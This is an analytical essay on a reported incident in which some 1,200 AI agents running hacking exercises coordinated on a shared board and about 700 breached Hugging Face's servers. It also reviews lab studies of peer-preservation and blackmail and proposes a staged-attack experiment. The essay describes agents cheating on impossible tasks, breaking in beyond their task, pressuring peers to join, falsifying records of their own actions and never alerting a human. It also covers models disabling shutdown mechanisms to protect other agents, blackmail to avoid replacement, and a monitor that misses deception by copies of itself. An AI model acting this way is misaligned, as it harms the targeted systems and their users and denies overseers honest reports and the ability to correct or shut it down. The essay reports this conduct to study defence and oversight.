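Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort real warnings from routine noise. A combination of warnings revealed the attack. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

The attackers still had about two days. Early on Saturday 11 July, they found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. By about 16:00 they could run their own programs there, and Hugging Face did not lock them out until 13 July. The attack was already fading by then because many agents, including the main coordinators, had all stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know. The defence therefore deserves only part of the credit for ending it. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious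 one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that human response time was part of the problem.

A defending system with the power to cancel passwords and disconnect machines might have ended the attack on Saturday morning, if it had recognised the attack by then. But it would also make mistakes. If it watched 100,000 accounts and wrongly cut off one in 10,000 each day, ten customers a day would lose access. A company could tolerate that if a person could restore accounts quickly, but a hospital might not.

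The agents had a custom of announcing risky steps so that others could object. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a plan, then went ahead because nobody had. A defending system with orders to act unless a person objects could likewise follow its orders while leaving people too little time to respond.

People could give defending systems small, reversible powers in advance, such as suspending a password for an hour, and keep larger decisions for themselves. This would help against an intruder that depends on stolen access, but much less against a system that already controlled factories or weapons, where defenders might need powers that people could not easily take back. Karnofsky suggests that governments might use AI to find dangerous projects and even interfere with them, and accepts that such uses raise many concerns.

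### What the 1,200 agents did

The July incident is the largest record so far of what AI agents do when others around them break the rules. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. The exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40% were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given impossible ones looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, most of them to learn how the exercises were marked.

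Probably far fewer than 500 agents refused to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board around its start, more than 90% soon joined in, so at most about 50 stayed out. Most of the other agents that did not take part had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task, and many questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that its task was impossible and its "peers" were attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

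In one case, an objection did stop an agent that had found a way to send email from a computer the group had broken into. The agent had asked the message board for consent to email a researcher and request access to private data. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would deceive a real person, and the first agent dropped it. So agents could restrain each other, and this veto was posted on the same message board that had spread the attack. Nobody knows what would have happened if several agents had objected as firmly to the attack itself.

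No agent told a human, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task, while others saw no easy way to report anything and did not look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

A single report might have been enough, which makes the agents' silence more striking. If each of 1,300 agents had even a 1-in-400 chance of alerting someone, and the chances were independent, at least one would have done so 96% of the time. This is the same calculation by which one rogue system becomes likely among many. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so they tended to share whatever kept them silent. People who want to count on informers need variety among the agents and an easy way for an agent to reach a person.

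The agents rarely traded favours. Most simply shared what they found, and some risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the group. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure, and told one that its sacrifice would save hundreds. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that agents sometimes adopted other agents' goals. A rogue system might persuade a defending system in the same way if the defender has to read its messages.

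This behaviour may not generalise far, because nobody had asked these agents to guard anything. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The models that Hugging Face used had been given defensive jobs, and they carried them out. A system's willingness to act against a rogue one may depend heavily on whether it has been told to stop intruders. If so, people could count on the systems they had assigned to defence but not on the many others that happened to see an attack.

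### Copies and strangers

Copies of one model understand each other unusually well. Messages on the board were terse and full of abbreviations, yet agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar models with similar tasks. One agent that was running out of resources handed its research to a new agent with the same task. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. This understanding would help loyal copies defend a network together, but it would also help a rogue copy recruit them.

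The incident allows a rough comparison between two models, both from OpenAI. The investigators received transcripts from 1,074 agents running the internal research model and 122 running Sol, all of which had used the board. They estimate that about 95% of the attackers ran the research model and 5% ran Sol. If these figures are right, about 62% of the research model's agents joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. The investigators did not make this comparison themselves, and the gap might exist only because Sol's agents ran at different times. Even so, Sol's agents did not reliably stay out of the attack.

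The investigators also used Sol to search the transcripts, which gave them an unplanned test of a monitor checking copies of itself. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A first search for deception also missed that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts.

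The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they could not rule it out. Ordinary mistakes could explain all of these failures, since Sol also overlooked large amounts of data for reasons unrelated to protecting anyone. A biased monitor is still a problem, whatever the reason for its bias. Such a bias fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that models give higher marks to models like themselves. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls should be independent of one another, and a monitor from another developer would be more independent.

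### Experiments on models protecting other models

In laboratory tests, models have also protected each other. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put seven models into simulated workplaces where doing the assigned job would lead to another AI agent being shut down. Without being told to protect the other agent, some models gave it better marks than it deserved or disabled the mechanism that would have shut it down. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism about 15% of the time when the model's records showed that the other agent had been uncooperative, and almost always when they showed that it had been helpful.

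This is bad news for anyone who relies on AI systems to shut each other down, but the test scenarios may have encouraged the behavior. A record of friendly cooperation followed by a threat to the other agent resembles the start of a story, and a model trained on human writing may continue it. The other agent in these tests had also done nothing dangerous, and a model that protects a harmless agent might not protect one that is attacking a hospital.

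Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let Claude discover that it was about to be replaced and gave it the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. If suspicion makes models behave better, tests will make defenders look more reliable than they are. Mythos 5 tended to treat real targets as simulated, so a defending system might also dismiss a real attack as part of an exercise.

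### A test closer to a real emergency

The Hugging Face attack is better evidence than a simulation in that it was real, but in other respects it was far from the emergency that matters here. The agents were trying to pass an exercise, not to harm anyone, and none had to choose between helping people and letting them die. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wanted investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. METR's own investigation in August did not cover that question.

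The incident is most informative about agents that nobody has assigned to defence, and much less about systems instructed to resist a rogue one. The unassigned agents consistently stayed silent across more than a thousand transcripts and at least two models, although later models may behave differently. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security and is changing its training to teach agents to stop when a task is impossible. This may prevent some attacks of this kind, but agents that stop will not necessarily raise the alarm.

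Developers could study those systems directly by staging an attack. Researchers would set up a closed network that looked like an ordinary company's, with dozens of agents doing routine work, a few assigned to security, and one playing the rogue. They would then vary one thing at a time:

- whether the rogue agent is a copy of the defenders, another model from the same developer, or a model from a different one
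- whether the others have been told to watch for misconduct, and have an easy way to reach a person
- whether reporting the rogue agent would make them fail their own tasks
- whether the rogue agent asks for help, and how many agents have already agreed

The researchers would record how many agents reported the attack, ignored it, hid it or joined it, and how long the first report took. Agents on the same network influence each other, so a network of a hundred agents would count as one observation. Each condition would therefore need many networks. With 200 networks in each condition, the researchers could reliably tell a 5% rate of failure to report from a 15% rate.

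The results would be more convincing if the agents did not suspect a test. Researchers could check this by running harmless drills on live company systems, much as firms send their staff fake phishing emails, and comparing the results with those from the closed network. If agents reported most staged attacks in both settings, even attacks by copies of themselves, people would have some reason to rely on them. If they reported other systems but protected their own copies, people would need defending agents from several developers. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the three investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one, which is a reason to run such drills soon.
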